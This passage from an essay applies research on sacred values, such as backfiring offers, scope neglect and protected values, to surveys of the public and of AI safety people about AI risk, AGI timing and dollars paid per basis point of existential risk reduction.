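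Valuing land very highly, but finitely, doesn't predict this reaction. Someone who weighs land against money may find $1 billion a year far too little, but she has no reason to be angrier at that offer than at no money at all. A person who cares mainly about consent might be angrier if she sees the payment as an attempt to buy her agreement. The researchers also couldn't assign people at random to be absolutists, so absolutists may differ in other ways, such as trusting the other side less and suspecting a trick in any payment. The deals were hypothetical, so the results describe what people said they felt and what they expected others to support.

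In two of the experiments, the sweetener was a life free of war or violence instead of money, and it also backfired. This fits poorly with the division between taboo and tragic trade-offs. Peace saves lives, so a person who holds life sacred should see a sacred value on both sides of the trade and find the choice painful but legitimate. People can apparently take even an offer of safety as a bribe when it is tied to a demand that they give up something sacred.

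The effect doesn't depend on religion. Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that material offers backfire over Jerusalem and Islamic law, but also over Iran's right to nuclear capability and the refugees' right of return, two issues that began without any clear religious meaning. The Iranian case is the closest of these to AI, because it concerns a technology and became sacred within living memory.

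### Quantity, and the birds in the oil ponds

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Psychologists call this weak response to quantity scope neglect. A sacred value is very unlikely to be the cause, because these people put a price on the birds, and anyone who held the birds sacred would have refused to.

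In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) find support for the explanation that people think more about the type of good than about its quantity. On this account, people who hear about the ponds think of dying birds and decide what that deserves, barely considering the number. Someone who hears that AI might kill a billion people, or eight billion, could respond the same way.

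People with a sacred value ignore quantity somewhat more often than others. In Lim and Baron's study, 36% of absolute opponents said that an act was worse if twice as many people committed it, compared with 50% of conditional opponents. But half of the conditional opponents also denied that it was worse, even though they were willing to trade. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, reports only a "weak tendency" for people with protected values to care less about the number of harmful acts.

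Even this tendency can reverse when a researcher asks the question differently. Bartels and Medin's *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* showed this with 74 undergraduates. In one scenario, a dam threatened 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students first decided whether to open the dam if two species would be lost, and then named the largest loss they would accept. The other half answered yes or no to a series of losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

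Among students who named their own limit, those with more protected values accepted smaller losses (a correlation of −0.57), even though leaving the dam shut would kill all 20 species. Researchers usually interpret such a result as quantity insensitivity. Among students who answered the series, those with more protected values accepted larger losses to save more fish (+0.38). Bartels and Medin think that asking for a limit makes people consider whether they should act at all, whereas the series implies that some trade is acceptable and draws attention to the net benefit. They borrow an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a man may hate to sell an heirloom at any price, but once he decides to sell, he holds out for the best price because he respects it.

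Each correlation rests on only 37 students. Baron has also objected that someone who gives the same answer for every number may simply prefer acting or not acting, and ignore quantity. But Baron's own work with Leshner suggests the same conclusion. They asked 52 people whether to allow harms such as the loss of an animal species or the painful death of a dolphin, in numbers from 1 to 125. People were less willing to allow larger numbers, and this effect did not differ detectably between values they had called absolute and other values. The main comparison included only 29 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, people who say in general that amounts don't matter often respond to amounts when they see them side by side.

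### How absolute the absolute values are

If people gave a value an infinite exchange rate, they would reject even the tiniest risk to it. Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 49 people to imagine regulating a new, genetically engineered wheat. In one case the wheat might halve child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries, but might also cause a fatal allergic reaction in one in a million people who ate it. In other cases it might drive wild species extinct. The researchers varied the probability of both the harm and the benefit.

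Some participants said they would accept a given wheat only if it did no harm, or would not accept it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved it in 43% of those cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5%. Where participants had made no absolute claim, the approval rates were 86% and 34%. So people who claimed an absolute value were much stricter, but many of them still answered differently depending on the chance of harm.

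Baron and Leshner suggest that such people may treat very small probabilities as zero. If so, they may still mean what they say about the value. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues have a more basic doubt, about whether infinite value is a coherent idea. Either way, the donor's offer of $1 million for a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction would probably fail to identify many people who pass the usual test for a sacred value. Consequence insensitivity was rare in the same experiment, where only 4% of answers rejected the wheat even if it did no harm.

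Absolute claims also weaken a little when people think about them. In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, the interviewer asked students to imagine benefits that would make each forbidden action acceptable. The students could do so for about half of their absolute answers, but they changed only 10% of those answers. In a later experiment with 63 people, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the questions where people had looked for counterexamples, and stayed at about 46% on the questions where they had not. An experiment between these two offered people a longer list of possible answers and found no significant overall change. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", which seems too dismissive because most of the opinions survived.

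The exceptions people thought of are as informative as the number who changed their minds. In the experiment with 63 people, those who searched for counterexamples to an absolute claim dropped it in 17 of 51 cases. In 9 of the 17, they had thought of giving up some of a thing to save more of it, such as a few species to save many. They had thought of a different kind of benefit in only 6, and that category included benefits such as human lives. So someone who would sacrifice one forest to save ten may still refuse to sell a forest, and someone who admits she would accept an AI risk to prevent a worse pandemic may still refuse every offer of money.

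Ginges and colleagues suspect that sacred values seem weak in the laboratory because researchers usually ask North American undergraduates about unrealistic situations. *Reframing Sacred Values* similarly contrasts college students who volunteer for experiments with random samples of people caught up in a real conflict. People who have built a career or a protest movement around AI risk are probably more like the settlers and refugees, who have also organised much of their lives around their issue. But nobody asked the settlers to search for counterexamples, so their values may be less rigid than their anger suggests.

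### Changing the description

According to Tetlock, people often give in to a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Baron and Leshner's experiment on conflicting values helps explain why the tragic version works. They asked people to imagine being US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief in Africa and civil rights enforcement. In 66% of cases where people treated both programmes as protected values, they still saw nothing immoral in cutting either one. But they were about twice as likely to say that such choices can always be avoided as when they treated neither programme that way. Someone who presents a trade-off as tragic therefore has to persuade people that the conflict is real.

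A smaller change in wording can have a similar effect. Ritov and Baron found that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to secure a gain. A person might refuse to let a company cut down a forest for economic growth, yet agree if it would avert a recession. Whether something counts as a gain or a loss depends on the starting point, which the question's writer can choose. The same person might answer a survey differently if it described the benefit of AI as faster growth rather than as preventing stagnation.

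Tanner and Medin found no such flexibility among the most committed people. When they described the same environmental outcomes in positive or negative terms, people with few protected values changed their choices, but people with strong ones did not. This suggests that Tetlock's finding may apply less to dedicated campaigners than to the public. It doesn't contradict his finding, because he added a second sacred value to the choice, while Tanner and Medin changed only how the outcomes were described.

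Rhetoric can also make an issue more sacred. Sloman reports that the political scientist Morgan Marietta gave undergraduates either absolutist arguments or arguments about consequences on issues such as the death penalty and gun ownership. The absolutist arguments did not change which side the students took, but students who read them were more likely to say that the issue was too important to settle by normal democratic politics. An activist's absolute language may therefore reflect rhetoric she heard recently as much as a settled refusal to make trade-offs.

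### Sacrifice for a cause

Many people would treat sacrifice as the surest sign of a sacred value. In an article excerpted by Library of Social Science (2016), Atran writes that devotion to God or a collective cause inspires efforts "independent of likely outcomes". In a review, Ginges and Atran argue that self-interest can't account for political violence and self-sacrifice, and that researchers need to look at both sacred values and group identity. They add that usually only a small part of a population turns to violence for a sacred cause.

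Sacred values and identity fusion are hard to separate in such cases because people who make great sacrifices often have both. Martel and colleagues measured both in the same people and found that each, analyzed alone, predicted willingness to fight and die for a cause. When they analyzed the two together, fusion was consistently the stronger predictor. These findings rest on questionnaire answers, and few people who say they would die for gun rights will ever face that choice.

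Finite stakes can also justify a large sacrifice. Jones, for example, calculates that a country should spend 15.8% of its income on reducing AI risk. A researcher who gives up a high salary to work on safety might hold survival sacred, feel at one with the cause, or have concluded that her work is worth more than the money. Her sacrifice shows that she cares, but not whether she would trade away some safety for a large enough gain.

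### Which markers identify a sacred value best

Anger that rises as an offer improves is the most telling marker. Ginges and colleagues found it only among people who had already declared the issue non-negotiable, and someone weighing costs against benefits would be less angry at a better offer. But the finding comes from comparing groups of people who saw different offers, so it is weak evidence about any one person. Someone could also react this way because she objects to having her consent bought.

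Refusal to trade ranks next, even though it defines a sacred value, because people can so easily say they would refuse. More than half of students' answers are refusals of this kind, and some of those students relent when the risk is tiny or when they think of an exception. A refusal is much stronger evidence if it persists across different amounts, probabilities and kinds of benefit, and if the person loses something by it.

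Outrage at a proposed trade is a less reliable marker. It is associated with absolute values, but also with strong feelings in general, and it depends on how someone describes the trade and what the listener's community forbids. Anger at a person for merely considering the trade is a better sign of an absolute value than anger at the person's choice, since people who accept trade-offs also get angry at choices they think are wrong.

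Quantity insensitivity is the weakest marker. It appears when people say how much they would pay to protect birds, it is only slightly more common among people with absolute values, and Bartels and Medin reversed it by changing the form of the question.

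## What surveys of the public show about moral opposition to AI

Psychologists have asked the American public some of the same questions about AI. The main study is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. To moralize something is to come to see it as right or wrong, not just useful or useless. This is weaker than holding something sacred, since a person can think AI art is wrong and still accept it for a large enough benefit. But the paper also reports the stronger attitude in most of the people who opposed a given use of AI.

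Few of these people are likely to work on AI safety, and the researchers did not ask them to trade extinction risk for anything. Their answers were collected for another purpose, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people committed to AI safety treat it as a sacred value.

### Headlines, opponents and a grading task

The paper first examines news headlines from 2018 to 2024 in a large collection of American media. Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, two technologies that many people oppose on moral grounds. In his own summary, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), Inzlicht gives the number of headlines as 69,890 and ranks AI above both other technologies. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT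 in late 2022.

Headlines are weak evidence about sacred values. A headline writer who accuses a company of stealing from artists uses moral language, but might be satisfied if the company paid the artists. Surveys come closer to measuring the markers of a sacred value. They asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed each use. Most of the opponents showed consequence insensitivity and quantity insensitivity. Most also showed universalism, the belief that something is wrong everywhere, even in a country where nobody objects to it.

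Opponents were a minority of the public for even the least popular use of AI, and a very small minority for the most popular, so those who gave absolute answers cannot have been most Americans. Inzlicht also calls the moralizers a minority, "despite how loud they are", in his introduction to a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

The paper's claims changed across versions. The second version contained two studies and reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses (art, companions and legal tools), leaving chatbots as the exception. By the fifth version, the abstract no longer singled out three uses. It said that most participants did not oppose AI, and that most opponents would keep their views even if AI proved beneficial. A later version added the headlines and a test of behaviour, and the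 latest added the range of 6% to 44% and the results on quantity and universalism. The early exception matters here because chatbots run on the general-purpose models that worry AI safety researchers most, and opposition to them seems to have been more open to evidence than opposition to AI art.

To test behaviour, the researchers went back to people from two of the surveys 75 or 573 days later and gave them a grading task. Participants could use AI for the task and stood to benefit if they did. Those whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

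This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because participants gave something up by avoiding AI. But people with strong moral objections still used AI more than half as often as average, and someone who held avoiding AI sacred would not have used it at all. A few of them may have refused completely. The long gap between survey and task also doesn't establish that moral objections reduced use. A person who already avoided AI when she answered the survey, perhaps because she found it unreliable, could have developed moral objections as a result of avoiding it. She would then have both a high score and low use, even though her objections didn't cause the low use.

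### One attitude or many

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others. If people objected to each use for a separate reason, such as copyright for AI art and mistakes for legal AI, their answers about one use would be a poor guide to their answers about another. The researchers analyzed the answers with structural equation models, which are statistical models used to explain many answers by a few underlying traits, or latent factors. A model with a single factor fitted best. The researchers conclude that people who moralize AI have a general moral feeling about it and do not weigh the risks and benefits of each use.

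The single factor could be something other than a moral feeling, though. Someone who distrusts AI companies has a practical reason to object to all of their products, and someone who expects AI to end in disaster has a reason to object to every use based entirely on consequences. Either belief would lead a person to give consistent answers about different uses of AI.

The paper also reports that moralizers typically justified their opposition in practical terms. In the summary on Marginal Revolution, Inzlicht takes this as a sign of rationalization. When someone offers three reasons to oppose AI and each fails under mild scrutiny, he writes, "you're probably not watching someone think. You're watching someone feel." That may often be true, but people who have thought carefully about a decision also tend to have several reasons for it, and giving up one doesn't oblige them to change their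 minds. An AI safety researcher who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe in five different ways will still be worried after a critic rules out one. To tell whether she is rationalizing, the critic would have to check whether her estimate of the total risk went down.

### The dispute over the absolutist question

Most opponents of AI said they would keep their views even if AI proved beneficial, but this finding depends on a survey question that researchers had already disputed when it was asked about genetically modified food. In 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 71% of American opponents of such food wanted to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. Inbar is also a co-author of the AI paper.

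Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and colleagues objected that respondents may not accept the premise that the food is safe. Suppose a woman believes that genetically modified maize causes cancer, and a survey asks whether she would still oppose it if the benefits were great and the risks tiny. She doesn't believe the risks could be tiny, so she answers based on the risks she believes are real and says she would still oppose it. The researchers record an absolute moral objection, but her answer only reflects her belief about cancer.

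This objection is even stronger for advanced AI. Millions of people have eaten genetically modified food for decades, so a respondent can at least picture the evidence that would show it to be safe. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about what would prove one safe. A person who hears "even if it proved safe" may think of a company announcing that its AI had passed the company's own tests, and it would be sensible to remain opposed in that case.

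There is also evidence in favor of using the question. Scott, Inbar and Rozin found that disgust predicted support for restricting modified food even after controlling for how risky and beneficial each respondent thought it was. If people opposed the food only because they thought it was dangerous, disgust should have added nothing to the prediction. Royzman and his colleagues dispute this as well, arguing that the study did not measure disgust properly. The AI paper also has questions that don't require respondents to imagine that AI is safe, such as whether it would be wrong in every country and whether a little of it is as bad as a lot. But people who are willing to make trade-offs often ignore quantities too, so the answers about quantity add little.

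Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment supports the critics, since only 4% of answers rejected the wheat even if it did no harm. The participants were not a representative sample and the wheat offered unusually large benefits, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 71%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who express absolute opposition in a survey would accept some version of the thing they oppose. To correct the question, researchers would first need to check whether respondents believe the premise. Until someone does this for AI, the share of opponents who sincerely hold an absolute view is unknown, though it is probably well below what the paper implies.

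An absolute moral objection to AI could also be reasonable. According to Inzlicht's introduction to her August 2026 essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts this, then asks whether the objection actually is reasonable given what researchers know about AI and moralization. Introducing another of her essays, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Inzlicht calls AI "normal technology" despite the hype and doom. People who share his view will find a refusal to bargain over AI odd. But anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone disagrees with him about the facts, and would do so even if neither of them held anything sacred.

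### Why opposition to AI art says little about AI safety

A survey about AI art and companions can't detect whether people treat preventing human extinction as a sacred value, and high scores would wrongly suggest that some people do. For example, an engineer at an AI company who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction might use chatbots all day to write code and plan her holidays. She would probably score close to zero for moralization on the paper's measures and use AI freely in the grading task, but she might refuse to accept a higher risk of extinction for any sum of money. An illustrator who thinks AI art is theft, however good it becomes, would score very high. He might also regard talk of extinction as advertising by AI companies and have no interest in preventing it.

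The question about proven safety also means something different for each of them. The illustrator objects to how companies obtained the training data, so proof that the product is safe would not answer his complaint. The engineer objects to the danger, so if she accepted that a system was safe, she would have no reason to oppose it and could truthfully say that she would change her mind. That answer would make her look willing to trade away safety, although a safe system would not require her to. Some people in AI safety would give the opposite answer for a reason unrelated to sacred values. Häggström, for instance, wants voters to decide on advanced AI even if it turns out to be safe, so he might keep opposing a safe system that nobody had voted for.

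So a high or low score on this measure shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether AI safety people hold survival sacred. The study is still a useful comparison because it shows that ordinary Americans, with no particular interest in catastrophe, readily give absolute answers about AI. If a survey found that most AI safety activists did the same, that by itself would not show that the movement is unusual.

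### A principle about machines that kill

Public opinion on weapons that choose and kill their own targets is closer to the subject of AI safety, because the issue is whether humans keep control over life and death. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. They measured principled opposition with three statements. One was that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, and the other two described autonomous weapons as unethical.

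Respondents also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 for five of the countries.

| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control (agreement) | Defence system that kills without human intervention (appropriateness) |
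|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

Anyone who meant "never" literally should have given the defence system a 1, the lowest rating. The averages and spread of the American answers imply that at least two-thirds of those who answered agreed with the "never" statement, but that at most slightly more than a quarter gave the system a 1. Many Americans must therefore have agreed with the rule but not fully applied it.

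They may have had reasons for answering this way. The system in the question defends against enemy soldiers, so people could see lives on both sides of the choice, which would make it a tragic trade-off. Some may also have thought that a machine acting without intervention was still under human control if a commander had switched it on. Jungherr and colleagues expect answers about an attacking weapon to be more closely tied to the principle. But Baron and Leshner found the same gap between general statements and particular cases. An activist's statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence deserves the same caution until someone asks her about particular cases.

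People who held the principle more strongly were more opposed to the autonomous killing system, but hardly differed from others in their average support for the six uses together. The best predictor of that average support was how beneficial people thought AI was for society in general. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.01 points less for each point of principled opposition. Even for the autonomous system alone, perceived benefits were about four times as strong a predictor as the principle.

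The weapons result seems to conflict with the single factor in the moralization study, where people who objected to one use of AI tended to object to the rest. The two results can both hold, because a rule against machines killing people doesn't cover the use of AI on satellite images, whereas a general dislike of AI applies to every use. The weapons result is more relevant to AI safety because it shows that people can hold a principle about one dangerous use of AI without rejecting the technology, just as an engineer can fear superintelligence and still write code with a chatbot.

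Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but those people were slightly more supportive. Their measure of risk included four statements, and Americans agreed most with the statement that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity, at 5.59 out of 7. The researchers suggest that worried people may want their own country to have a powerful technology if its rivals will have it anyway. Another possibility is that people who see large risks think AI matters more, for good and ill. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, many people who say that AI might threaten humanity's existence are willing to see armies use it, and so do not treat the threat as a reason to reject every use of AI.

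### Safety against innovation

None of these questions made people give anything up. A choice experiment comes closer, because respondents must pick one of two packages and lose whatever the other offers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

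Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. It had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied them either nationally or internationally. The computer assigned these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

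Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the gap implies that safety won about six times in ten when the aims differed. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China, it fell just short of statistical significance. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, and weaker among those with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs.

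Most people evidently treated safety from AI as an important consideration that other things could outweigh. If most had held it sacred, safety would have won nearly every time, but proposals for innovation did fairly well, and their average rating was above the middle of the scale. There could still be a minority who never give way. Safety would win the same six in ten choices if one-fifth of respondents chose it every time and the other four-fifths ignored the proposals' aims. To find such people, the researchers would have to look at each person's choices across all nine pairs.

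The experiment also presented a milder choice than a real trade-off. Both proposals were for regulation, and choosing innovation did not mean accepting a stated number of deaths. Respondents could take "AI harms" to mean a lost job or a wrongful arrest as easily as extinction. Lundgren and Tallberg also did not vary the amount of safety or innovation offered, so their results do not show how much of one respondents would trade for the other.

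### Extinction compared with near-extinction

One baseline for judging whether AI safety people respond unusually to quantities is how much worse people think extinction is than a slightly smaller catastrophe. The standard comparison comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction takes away humanity's whole future. Schubert (2018) explains in a talk on the research, *Psychology of existential risk*, that Parfit expected most people to disagree with him because they would focus on the individuals who die.

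In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that prediction with a slightly altered version of the comparison. Their 2,507 participants came from the British public, the American public and British universities. Participants agreed that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not generally consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe whose survivors could rebuild.

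Somebody who counts deaths carefully would give the same answer, so this need not be quantity insensitivity of the kind found in the study of birds in oil ponds. With 8 billion people alive, Parfit's smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million. Counting only those deaths, the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Most participants left out the future, and without it, even someone fully sensitive to the number of deaths might see nothing special about the last 1%.

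More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about its long-term consequences. The same happened when extinction involved less direct harm, or when the victims were an animal species. Schubert and colleagues also report that people did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopia. This last result fits poorly with a sacred value, because someone who refuses to weigh survival against anything else has no reason to care how good the future would be. It fits better with people weighing up what extinction would destroy.

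AI safety people who follow Bostrom's reasoning about future generations would answer as Parfit did, unlike most of the public. This difference would be weak evidence of a sacred value, because it comes from counting more people, and someone who thought the stakes were very large but finite would give the same answer. It would be more informative to vary how good the future is and check whether their answers changed as the public's did.

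Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, return to the subject and also ask how likely and how important people think extinction is. In a 2023 preprint, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, the same four researchers reported that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. People said the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. They wanted society to spend much more on prevention, but ranked it as one of several important issues. One would expect such a threshold from people who weigh a risk by its size. However, the competing issues, such as disease and war, also kill people, so putting one of them first is not the same as accepting money for a higher risk of extinction.

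## What AI safety people answer when asked to rank or price the risk

AI safety people often say how large they think the risk is, but less often what they would give up to reduce it. No published survey of them seems to have included the questions psychologists use to detect a sacred value, such as whether they would oppose something however great its benefits. Nobody seems to have measured their identity fusion with the cause, or how far they see it as a matter of right and wrong. But they have said when they think humanity should build advanced AI, which dangers deserve more money, and how many dollars a basis point reduction in existential risk is worth. A few have also said how much extinction risk they would accept in exchange for something else.

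### "We should never build AGI"

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. Respondents said when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. The options ran from an absolute answer, "We should never build AGI", to building it as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "Eventually, but not soon".

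Anyone who treated a rule against building such systems as sacred should have chosen "never", so the result is evidence against respondents holding that view. It is not evidence against their treating human survival as sacred. Someone who did could have chosen either answer, since they might be content to wait for a safe version.

This evidence also comes from very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people at most. Their average ratings of statements elsewhere in the survey are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated those statements. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship in Cambridge, and invited only people with a publication or at least a year's experience in machine learning. That would exclude many activists in Pause AI and Stop AI, who are the most likely to say "never".

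People of any profession who did say "never" mostly disagreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 1.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon. They may have rejected AGI for a reason based on consequences, namely that they thought nobody could control it. But rejecting AGI could also have led them to that belief, since Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tend to deny that a trade-off is necessary.

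### Moving resources away from AI takeover

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed its attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

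The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, and scored the answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78. Work on "better futures", which tries to improve the future assuming humanity survives, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control to pursue goals nobody intended, averaged −0.14.

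The average was slightly negative, even though misaligned AI is the danger most closely associated with the field. If nobody chose the extreme answers, about eight more people said "less" than said "more". Still, a group that considered any shift toward "less" a betrayal would not have produced a negative average.

However, moving a grant from one danger to another does not trade safety for an ordinary good. Many people also count a permanent AI-backed dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Someone who treated preventing existential catastrophe as sacred could move money from preventing AI misalignment to preventing human takeover whenever she thought it would lower the total risk, without compromising that value.

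The support for better futures is harder to reconcile with a sacred value. A person who gave survival strict priority over the quality of the future would fund work on quality only once extra money could no longer improve the chance of survival. Given their estimates of the risk, few attendees can have thought that point had come. But the averages don't show whether the people who wanted more work on better futures were the same people who wanted less on misaligned AI. The organisers would have to compare each person's answers to find out.

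Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. They seem to have been asking where the next dollar would do the most good, since work on a distant danger can wait. But people who treat AI safety as a sacred value could also time their spending this way, so the pattern doesn't show that the attendees don't.

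Critics thought the question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed that the budget could grow and voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed it was fixed, so to be consistent they had to vote for less of something. The −0.14 may therefore reflect how people understood the question more than any wish to spend less on the problem.

The critics also objected to the choice of guests. One estimated that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and noted that some attendees, before answering, had seen widely read memos that promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic listed groups with distinct views, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Pause AI, and doubted that the summit included enough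 of their leading thinkers. If few people from those groups attended, the survey mostly missed the people who might refuse to move a dollar away from misaligned AI. One respondent did ask for a separate category for a pause in AI development, so they could mark it "much more".

In some parts of the field, people debate whether survival is worth more than preventing suffering. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked whether the next dollar would do more good against s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, than against existential risks. One reader replied that from a utilitarian point of view, it was unclear whether a future with surviving humans would be better than nothing, but that from a humanist point of view, they preferred to focus on survival. Someone who held survival sacred would not make its value depend on how happy the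 future turns out to be.

Such answers don't represent the field as a whole. According to *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, a report on the polls, most of the 14 researchers on the first panel to answer specialise in s-risks. Another reader declined to answer, saying his responses could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on what the words meant.

### Dollars per basis point

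In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars effective altruists should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). An answer would help funders choose between projects. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century. Eliminating that risk would be worth about a hundredth as much as a one-basis-point reduction, so an expensive asteroid project would be a poor use of money.

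Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million for work that reliably removed a basis point, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity would not last. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding the work but favoured more research into it. Zhang opposed paying far more than $10 billion, with some exceptions. The table gives other answers from the discussion.

| Method | Dollars per basis point |
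|---|---|
| One member's estimate of what good grants can achieve | $25 million to $50 million |
| Estimate of how much the risk would rise if effective altruism lost $2 billion | $154 million |
| Another member's gut feeling | $1 billion |
| $5,000 for each of the 7 billion people then alive | $3.5 billion |
| Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion for saving the world | $20 billion |
| $5,000 per person, extended to future years with a 5% discount rate | $70 billion |

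The highest answer is 2,800 times the lowest. NunoSempere, who gave the $70 billion answer, thinks that people confused the value of safety with what they should pay for it (*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, 2026). NunoSempere once estimated that a good pair of headphones was worth $6,000 to $100,000 in better mental health and higher productivity. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 for them would be foolish. Similarly, a donor who thinks a basis point is worth $70 billion should still look for someone who can deliver it for $50 million.

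Removing a basis point of extinction risk saves, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. At Zhang's $100 million, that comes to $125 per life, compared with the $10 million that US agencies use. Zhang's figure reflects what effective altruists expected to be able to buy with a limited budget, not what Zhang thinks a life is worth. The forum member who arrived at $154 million wrote that a basis point was worth many times the world's yearly output, but that paying so much would waste money that could buy more safety elsewhere.

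The prices are therefore very weak evidence of whether anyone holds survival sacred. Forum members put the money available to effective altruism at around $50 billion. At $10 billion per basis point, all of it would buy a reduction in extinction risk of five basis points. At $100 million, it would buy 500, if such opportunities didn't run out. Someone who would never accept money for a higher risk of extinction would also refuse the expensive project, because the same money could reduce the risk more elsewhere. These donors already intend to spend the money on their cause, so choosing between projects is a routine trade-off within it, and nobody in the discussion was asking them to accept less safety in exchange for profit.

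Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, arrived at its $200 trillion figure while estimating how much good its last dollar would do. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the estimate, used faster responses to new pathogens as a conservative example of work that could absorb a lot of money, and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. NunoSempere notes that a donor could prefer a basis point for $20 billion to spending the same sum on global health, and still expect to find a much better deal elsewhere.

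### Whether the prices follow the quantities

The discussion is better evidence on quantity insensitivity. Another member asked Zhang about a $100,000 project that would remove a thousandth of a basis point of risk, the same cost per basis point on a much smaller scale. Zhang would fund that too, but doubted that anyone could estimate such small effects reliably and pointed out that staff time would add a lot to the cost of a small grant. Zhang gave the example of a $100,000 project that would cut the risk from asteroids by a tenth.

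Zhang's price thus fell a thousandfold when the benefit did. In the study of oil ponds, people offered only about 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. The comparison is slightly unfair to the people in the bird study, because each of them saw only one number. The other member had pointed out to Zhang that the rate was the same, so a different answer would have looked inconsistent.

Wording also affected the answers, and could apparently double or halve a price even for someone used to calculating. The member with the lowest price in the table first estimated that $50 million in well-directed grants could comfortably buy a basis point. The member then imagined taking $100 million away from organisations that work on the long-term future to buy a single basis point, found this a bad deal, and halved the estimate.

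### From prices to funding rules

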